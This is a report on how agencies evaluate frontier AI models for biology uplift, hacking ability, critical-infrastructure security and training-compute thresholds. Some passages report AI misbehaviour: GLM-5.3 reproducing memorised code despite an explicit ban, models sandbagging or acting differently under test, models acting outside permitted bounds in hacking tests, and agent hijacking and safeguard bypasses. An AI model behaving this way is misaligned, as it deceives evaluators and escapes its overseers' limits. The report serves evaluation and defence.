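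They would also divide the task into segments that people can attempt separately. In the pilot, anyone who failed on the first day of an attempt could not continue to the second or third, so that attempt produced no data on the later steps. With separate segments, researchers could discover that a model helps people prepare a sample but not handle an instrument, and developers could use that finding to decide where to put a safeguard. They raise the possibility of models refusing to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment. This would frustrate many students, and the report does not estimate the size of that drawback.

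More contentiously, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should abandon formal significance tests. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a detailed description of where volunteers go wrong is more useful than a single verdict. They have a point about description, since a table of pass rates would not have revealed the imaginary red button. But a government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and an account of ten people can't provide that. Random assignment deals with differences between people reasonably well if there are enough participants.

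Their own rule for the size of a study shows how many that might be. They suggest that if an attacker had only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, a study should have at least 100 people using the model, in order to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. Even then, the chance of seeing one or more successes would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

For a 95% chance, the study would need about 300 people in that group alone, all under observation in a working laboratory.

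### Larger effects on paper than at the bench

Two trials that appeared in February 2026 give firmer numbers, one for computer tasks and one for physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology questions and coding problems, with either language models or ordinary internet access. Accuracy was about 5% with internet access and over 17% with the models, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 5% accuracy is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives accuracy of about 18%.

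The effect varied widely by task. On one coding task, participants with models scored 0.778 on average and those without scored 0.167. Models gave no advantage on a virology test that required long written answers, where participants scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. On many of the other tests, beginners with models came close to the experts or beat them.

The physical trial found less benefit from models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes itself as the largest and longest randomised trial of beginners doing complex biology in a real laboratory. Models helped people grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is the hand movements. Beginners may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong, or not know what to ask next. The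 study concludes that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with laboratory work.

The tests that government testers can run quickly measure only what a model knows. A benchmark can show within a day that a new model knows more biology than the last one, but not whether it would help a beginner do better at laboratory work.

The laboratory results are also getting old, since the February trial used models from mid-2025 and o1 was older still. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company treats the model as capable of helping to make known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones. Anthropic uses this category for models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, and it released Opus 5.5 with extra biological safeguards. Anthropic based the classification on its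 own tests, and a cautious company may apply it before the evidence is conclusive. Even so, a weak effect from a 2025 model is not a good reason to expect the same from Opus 5.5.

Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every new model, since planning, ethical review and the experiments take weeks to months. They propose a few very large trials, perhaps shared among several institutions, to find out exactly where models help. Researchers would then build automated tests around those situations, such as showing each new model a simulated video of a beginner making a mistake and checking whether it spots the mistake. These tests would be closer to real work than exam questions are, but researchers would still need to check them against real beginners from time to time. The team found with its voice assistant that changing how people talk to a model can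 help or hinder them as much as changing what the model knows.

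## How agencies test hacking ability and AI in critical infrastructure

Testing whether a model can hack is easier than testing whether it can help a beginner in a laboratory. The model can carry out most of an attack itself, and a program can check whether the attack worked. Testers don't need volunteers and can repeat an attempt as often as their budget allows. This is probably one reason the NIST centre has published more detailed results on hacking than on weapons.

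### Choosing the tasks

In April 2026 the NIST centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026).

Only one of the nine covered hacking. The centre built it from 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges on a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. In these challenges, the player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Producing the flag proves that the break-in worked, so nobody has to judge the answer.

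The choice of benchmarks can decide the result. The centre fixed its list in advance so that no tester could look at the scores and keep only the benchmarks on which a Chinese model did badly. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but on the centre's list it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek could have got its result without falsifying anything, by reporting the tests that suited its model, as developers tend to do.

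ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to real work than capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles designed to be solvable. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns up to 16 flags per flaw, from reaching the faulty code and crashing V8 up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. These partial marks distinguish a model that can only crash V8 from one that can do nothing, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would fail both.

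### Tools and budgets

A language model only produces text. To let it hack, testers connect it to an agent program, which runs the commands the model writes and returns the output so the model can write the next command. The NIST centre used the basic agent in Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Giving every model the same agent makes the comparison fairer, though an attacker would adapt the tools to the model.

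The centre limits each attempt by tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, because a limit in minutes would penalise a model on a slow server. Each capture-the-flag challenge had a budget of one million weighted tokens. Output counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and total input, including text the model rereads at every step, counts at 2%. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 tokens of new material and takes in 10 million tokens altogether. It has then used

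200,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 492,000

weighted tokens, or about half its budget.

A million output tokens cost about $3.50 at DeepSeek's list price. Someone trying to steal from a bank would spend more than that on one promising weakness, so a model's failure within this budget is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

For open-weight models, the centre downloads the weights and runs them on cloud servers it controls, so the developer never sees the test questions and cannot change the model during the test. But the testers might set the model up badly, so the centre checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark before relying on the other results.

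### What the error bars cover

Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 hacking tasks, or 60%. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the score has a standard error (its typical distance from the success rate for the whole pool) of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 15 points, so the interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%. If the model solved 240 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 60%, but the margin would fall to about 5 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks cut it only to about a third.

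Another model that solved 20 of the same 40 tasks would score ten percentage points lower, but the two intervals would mostly overlap. Testers can compare the two models more precisely by looking at their results task by task. They can also repeat each task, which reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky attempt. But ten attempts at each of 40 tasks give a less reliable estimate than one attempt at each of 400, because repetition doesn't correct for a set of tasks that happens to be unusually easy.

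A published margin may be one standard error rather than a 95% margin. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 ± 2.9% of the capture-the-flag challenges. For 285 tasks, the formula above gives a standard error of 2.9 points, the same as the printed figure, so the 95% margin is almost twice that.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, 21.4 ± 0.9%, looks surprisingly precise for a test with 41 flaws. A margin that small would account for differences between flaws only if the model did almost equally well on all of them. More likely, the calculation treated the 16 flags for each flaw as independent trials, which they are not, since a model that cannot crash the program is unlikely to take it over. So the margin probably understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on other flaws. NIST has itself argued, in NIST AI 800-3, that evaluators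 should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results.

### Putting models on one scale

To combine results from many benchmarks, the centre uses item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

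When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. These margins, unlike the ones in the GLM-5.2 table, are 95% intervals. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by

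10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

The centre also uses the method to estimate results for tests it did not run. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated a score of 32% for the full set, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Running fewer challenges saves money, but it means the evaluation's only hacking score is partly a prediction.

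A single scale also hides differences between kinds of hacking. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 was about five points ahead on the capture-the-flag challenges, though that lead could be due to chance. A company worried about attacks on browsers would learn more from the separate scores than from the combined one.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

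Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the top level, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. Most of Kimi K3's score therefore came from steps that would not yet give an attacker control.

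The institutes also used a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The range, called The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

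Kimi K3 completed the attack once. The best two closed models had done so in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the test gives only a rough idea of how reliable the model is. But an attacker doesn't need reliability if failure costs nothing. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be

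1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a route to the target. In a real company, failed attempts may alert someone. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the model could attack a bank with a security team watching its network.

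GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was three points higher than in the centre's report two weeks earlier, a larger change than the reported error margins would suggest. The assessment does not explain the increase, so small differences between scores from separate reports warrant caution.

### Following foreign models over time

CAISI began its public series on Chinese models in September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI repeats many of the same benchmarks, so it can estimate how far Chinese developers are behind by the age of the American model that a new Chinese one matches.

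Others have made similar estimates for open-weight models. UK AISI combines short tasks at four levels of difficulty with simulated networks, and found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking index from the research organisation Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Source | Model | Subject | Estimated lag |
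|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Leading open-weight models | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering that they come from different tests. But a lag in months does not measure the difference in ability. If American models improve quickly, a developer that stays six months behind may still fall further behind in ability.

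GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NIST centre's assessment of 17 September ranked the model the best open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

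Chinese and American models also differ in their safeguards. The centre measured the American models' hacking ability with their external filters off, though the public uses them with the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of the centre's openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. Anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its refusal training.

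Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from that comparison, but the centre's earlier results on GLM-5.2 are consistent with it. A criminal may get more help from a somewhat weaker model without effective safeguards than from a stronger one that refuses.

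In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in the behaviour and security of Chinese models. For example, a model might write weaker code when the user appears to work for an American agency. A capture-the-flag benchmark would not reveal this, because it only tests capability. Testers would have to suspect the problem and give the model matched requests from different users.

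The centre does test some security properties directly, including resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to follow. The centre tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Its automated search for new attacks found some that worked, though GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested.

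### The classified benchmark

Under Order 14409, the Treasury, NSA and CISA control a classified hacking benchmark that must support a yes-or-no decision on whether a model is "covered". Officials have not disclosed the benchmark's tasks, budgets or threshold, or whether it reuses tests such as ExploitBench.

Any threshold will be hard to apply to models near it. Suppose a model had to solve 24 of 40 tasks, or 60%, to qualify. A model with a true success rate of 55% would qualify about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would fall short about a fifth of the time. More tasks would reduce these errors, and the director can consider other evidence before deciding.

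The agencies also have to choose how to count repeated attempts. Kimi K3 would have met the threshold in July if completing The Last Ones once were enough, but it would have fallen far short if the rule required success in half the attempts. The first rule makes sense if an attacker can easily retry, and the second is more relevant if the attacker gets only one chance.

### Mjölnir tests the defences of a utility's AI

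Power companies have to worry about attacks both by AI models and on the models they use. In April 2026, Lawrence Livermore and the Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes how the testbed works.

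Utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and research institutions can upload a model and choose adversarial tests to run on it. The tests check whether an attacker could manipulate the model's behaviour or extract private information from it. DOE's announcement does not list individual attacks, but an attacker targeting a demand-forecasting model, for example, could alter several temperature readings slightly, so that each still looked normal but the forecast was badly wrong. Another attacker could query the model thousands of times to work out how much electricity one factory uses.

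Mjölnir measures how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and whether its performance would "degrade under failure or compromise scenarios" (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). The resulting figures let users compare models directly.

Suppose one forecasting model is normally wrong by 2% and another by 3%. After the same tampering, the first is wrong by 15% and the second by 5%. Only an attack test would give a utility a reason to choose the second model, since it is slightly less accurate under normal conditions.

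Good results apply only to the attacks that the user ran, and someone may soon invent a better one. The results are also of little use for assessing frontier risk, because many of the models that utilities use for forecasting are specialised and much smaller than frontier models. Mjölnir is therefore mainly a security service for the energy industry.

### Stormbreaker adds agents and a changing environment

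Livermore and the same DOE office announced Stormbreaker in July. It extends Mjölnir to large language models and AI agents working in simulated power systems and other operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers and valves. Simulation matters because an agent that sends the wrong command to a real breaker could cut off customers' power.

According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), ordinary benchmarks test different models on the same challenges. That makes models easy to compare, but an agent's success also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker lets users vary these as well.

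In configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more components and measures the effect. For example, an agent that has to find out why a breaker opened might succeed in 6 of 20 attempts with access only to network logs, and in 15 of 20 when the tester adds a tool for reading the breaker's settings and changes nothing else. The operator would learn that the tool is valuable to a repair crew and that an intruder's agent should not be able to reach it.

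In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. They might start with one substation, then use five and then twenty, or add misleading alarms. This avoids a problem with fixed tests, which stop distinguishing between models once they all do well. On the three mathematics benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report, for example, all five models in the results table scored at least 95%.

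This flexibility can quickly increase the number of runs needed. Four models, five sets of instructions, three sets of tools and four environments make 240 combinations, so ten attempts at each would take 2,400 runs. The combination that scores best will also tend to be one that got lucky, so it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

Stormbreaker is more directly relevant to frontier risk than Mjölnir because operators can use it to study how an attacker might use AI. DOE's announcements include no results for named models from either testbed, so outsiders can see that the methods are sensible, but not how well any frontier model can attack a power system.

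### Why a score can be too low or too high

Testers underestimate a model if they do not draw out its full ability. Z.ai recommends a prompt for mathematics questions that tells GLM-5.2 how to lay out its explanation and answer. Without it, the model's scores on the NIST centre's tests were 5% to 10% lower. A hacking test involves many more choices of tools and instructions than a mathematics question, so a poor setup could lower a model's score more. Testers can reduce the problem by trying several agents and larger budgets. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they have not found the limit of the model's ability.

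Refusals can have the same effect, since a model that declines a task scores no better than one that cannot do it. The centre switches off external filters on American models for this reason, but in its GLM-5.2 tests it left the refusal training in every model.

Leaked questions push scores up. SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, uses problems from public code repositories that models may have seen in training. The centre built its own software benchmark, PortBench, and has not published it. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%, a gap of five points. On PortBench they scored 44% and 60%, a gap of 16 points. Leakage would produce this pattern, but PortBench may also be harder for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both benchmarks, with 73% and 41%. A better check would be to write new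 questions as similar as possible to the public ones and see whether scores fall.

Models can also pass a test without using the skill it is meant to measure. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model remembered much of the original code, so it could look for differences instead of analysing the program. That shortcut would not help find an undiscovered flaw in the original code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some it only confirmed what the model had already found.

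That behaviour broke no rule. In separate tests, however, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly prohibited this, Pogorelec reported. A tester who checked only the final answers would have counted these runs as successes. Disconnecting the model from the internet does not prevent this, because the code is already in its weights. Testers need to read the records of what the model did, or use code it cannot have seen.

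A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which can make its measured hacking ability too low or too high. It might underperform on hacking tasks to appear less capable, or refuse a request that it would accept from a customer. It might also attack more freely than in real use if it treats the target as fictional. Capture-the-flag challenges are especially easy to recognise as tests. Testers can compare a model's behaviour in more realistic environments with its behaviour in obviously artificial ones, but its written reasoning may not show whether it has recognised a test. The centre's published reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not describe any check for test awareness.

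### Keeping a hacking test contained

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that models acted outside the permitted bounds during hacking tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. Testers have reason to give a model wide freedom, since tight limits may hide what it can do. But they have often switched off the filters that would restrain it in ordinary use, so the test environment has to restrain it instead.

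The institute recommended that testers justify any internet access instead of granting it by default. If a task needs the internet, they can often supply copies of the necessary websites inside the closed network. The institute also advised testers to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to monitor tests as they run so that they can block an action before it does harm. Clear rules are still worth writing, but testers cannot rely on them alone, because GLM-5.3 violated an explicit ban. That autumn, NIST published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation.

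## How training compute is measured and what it can show

Testers can't check whether a model could help with weapons or hacking until the model exists. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can be estimated earlier, because the developer has to plan for it before booking the chips. Several governments have therefore written compute thresholds into their AI rules. Training compute is easy to calculate for a simple training run and much harder for the kind that produces today's leading models.

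### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Writers use "FLOPs" for both, which causes mistakes. For example, the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes Korea's threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but the law sets a total of 10^26 operations.

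Nvidia says its H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A machine that performed 10^26 operations every second would need about 100 billion H100s.

Exponents that look close can also represent very different amounts of compute. A model trained with 10^26 operations took ten times as much arithmetic as one trained with 10^25.

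### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model's design. A language model contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. With *N* parameters, this forward pass costs about 2*N* operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, or 4*N*. Each token therefore costs about 6*N*, and training on *D* tokens costs

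C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the comparison of each token with the others in the same passage, which makes up a larger share of the total as passages get longer. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for any one token. For these models, *N* is the number of active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), which uses the formula to compare open models.

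The other method starts from the chips:

C = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on the model's arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips run below peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

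### A worked example

This section uses Llama 3.1 405B only as an example, because Meta published figures for it that most leading developers keep private. Meta released the model in July 2024, and it is far less capable than today's frontier models.

The model has 405 billion parameters. Meta's model card, reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, gives about 15 trillion training tokens, so the first method yields

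6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens and fits the model card's "15T+". Erben and colleagues get 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation that accounts for passage length.

The card also lists 30.84 million H100 hours. Meta reported utilisation of about 40% in the main phase of training, so the second method yields

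(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25

Both methods give roughly 4 × 10^25. The chip-based figure is 16% above Meta's, possibly because average utilisation was lower over the whole job than in the main phase. An average utilisation of 35% would remove the gap.

Estimates often agree less well than this. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Choosing the wrong peak speed can cause a larger error. The H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so someone who used that speed by mistake would get 8.8 × 10^25 for Llama, close to the 10^26 threshold in several laws.

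### Which thresholds are in force

Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set three computing thresholds for reporting. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold was presumably meant to cover specialised biology models, which can be far smaller than chatbots. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre had to report its location and total computing power. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

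The order's cluster threshold was based on the theoretical maximum speed "for training AI" but did not name a number format, so whether a cluster exceeded the limit could depend on the format used. In July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. Its maximum speed is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit format, just under the limit, and almost twice the limit in 8-bit format.

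In Europe, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for counting a model as general-purpose, provided that it generates language, or images or video from text. Developers of models above that threshold must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines was due to start a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was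 trained with well over 10^25 operations, have until August 2027 to comply.

Under a rule in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than most companies would use to adapt a model.

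South Korea's threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations. The law and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that developers above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report on what they have done. In September 2025 the Korean government said that no model anywhere had yet reached 10^26, Asia Business Daily reported. That was doubtful, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation reaches that total in about 29 days, and xAI had owned such a cluster for more than a year. But developers rarely publish their totals, so the government may have had no way to know.

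No federal compute threshold appears to be in force in the United States. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, also used 10^26, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of models above 10^26 to submit to DOE testing before release, but Congress has not passed it. At the state level, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models above 10^26, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure.

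| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| Order 14110 | 10^20 per second for a cluster | Report location and computing power | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 (in guidelines) | Document the model and its data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify, evaluate, report incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
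| Korean AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Manage risks, protect users, report | In effect since January 2026 |
| California law | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York law | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Due to take effect January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Submit to DOE testing | Not enacted |

### Who does the counting

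Developers count their own compute. Under the Commission's guidelines they can use either method, or another, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and write down their assumptions. That margin is sensible for a model at ten times the threshold, but near the threshold it can leave unclear which side a model falls on. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the threshold, and still be within the permitted error.

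When a company doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the research organisation's method for its database of notable models. The inputs may be a reported number of chips, a training period or a guess at the model's size, so estimates for secretive companies can be rough.

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned the study by Erben and colleagues to help work out the rules. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. For Llama, that gives about 4.1 × 10^25. The Commission did not adopt this requirement. It would have added little work, since a developer that can afford a run of this size surely tracks its chip-hours. The regulator could also have used a large gap between the two figures to spot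 a mistake.

DOE's laboratories could help because they know how supercomputers perform in practice. Oak Ridge's Frontier, for example, reaches about two-thirds of its theoretical peak on the standard test for ranking supercomputers. That test uses 64-bit arithmetic, so the result is a poor guide to performance in AI training, but laboratory staff could use the same skills that explain the shortfall to judge whether a company's claimed utilisation was plausible. They could also run training jobs of known size and check which logs or power readings give the correct total compute.

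NIST could turn such work into a standard method, with agreed rules on what to count and how to state the uncertainty. Neither NIST nor DOE seems to have published a procedure for auditing a company's training compute. Order 14110 gave DOE a small formal role by requiring the commerce secretary to consult the energy secretary on the reporting thresholds, but this role ended with the order.

### What belongs in the total

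The formulas assume that a developer trains one model once on existing text. But a developer may use other models to write the training data or grade the answers, and somebody has to decide whether to count the compute those models use. The Commission's position differs on several points from that of the study it commissioned.

| Computing used for | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
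|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded data | Exclude if reusable for other models |
| Generating public synthetic data | Exclude | Exclude |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Exclude | Exclude |
| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
| Merging separately trained models | Count the training of each | Count any shared starting model once |
| Minor items | 30% error margin overall | Need not track items totalling under 20% |

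Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. Developers often generate far more than they need and keep the best. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, each kept token takes 10 × 2*N* = 20*N* operations to generate and 6*N* to train on, so generation would account for more than three-quarters of the total. Under the rule that Erben and colleagues prefer, the developer could leave out the compute used for generation.

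They argue that synthetic data is like any other dataset because a developer can store, sell or reuse it, and a buyer may not know how much compute was used to make it. They add that counting this compute penalises companies that generate data themselves over companies that buy it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count, which left the Commission little room to exclude it altogether.

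In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) shows how much the training compute total for Google's Gemma 3 12B depends on what is counted. The student's own training took 1.34 × 10^24 operations. Including the compute used to run the teacher raises the total to 2.46 × 10^24, and including the teacher's training raises it to 5.80 × 10^24, more than four times the first figure. All three totals are below the European threshold, but a somewhat larger student could be above or below it depending on the counting rule. Excluding the teacher's training avoids counting the same work again for every student, but it also means that a student may gain much of a very large model's ability while its own total stays small.

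Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because most of the computing can go into the model's attempts at a task rather than into learning from them. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11. A count that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues would include the attempts, because they depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training anything else. The Commission's general rule, to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, also supports including them.

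Training after the initial stage used to add little to a language model's total computing. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama 3.1 405B's later training took only about 1% as much computing as its initial training on text. They put the later training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, at about 20% of its total. A count of chip-hours automatically includes all this work if it ran on the developer's own machines. If the developer paid to use another company's model to generate or grade answers, that work ran on chips whose logs the developer can't see.

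No rule counts the computing that users spend when they run a finished model. Erben and colleagues leave it out because it happens after the developer has finished. Yet it can change what the model achieves. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, they allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, processing that many tokens would take about

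2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 8 × 10^19

operations, less than a 400,000th of its training compute. An attacker can therefore buy a long, persistent attempt for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent, and the model's official total stays the same.

### Checking a company's figures

The simplest check is to ask for both estimates and see whether they fit the other facts about the model. EU regulators can already demand the documents. The check would catch a slip such as using the wrong peak speed, but a dishonest company could invent consistent numbers. A regulator might then notice that the model performs much better than its reported compute would suggest. That would justify asking questions, though the developer may have found a better training method.

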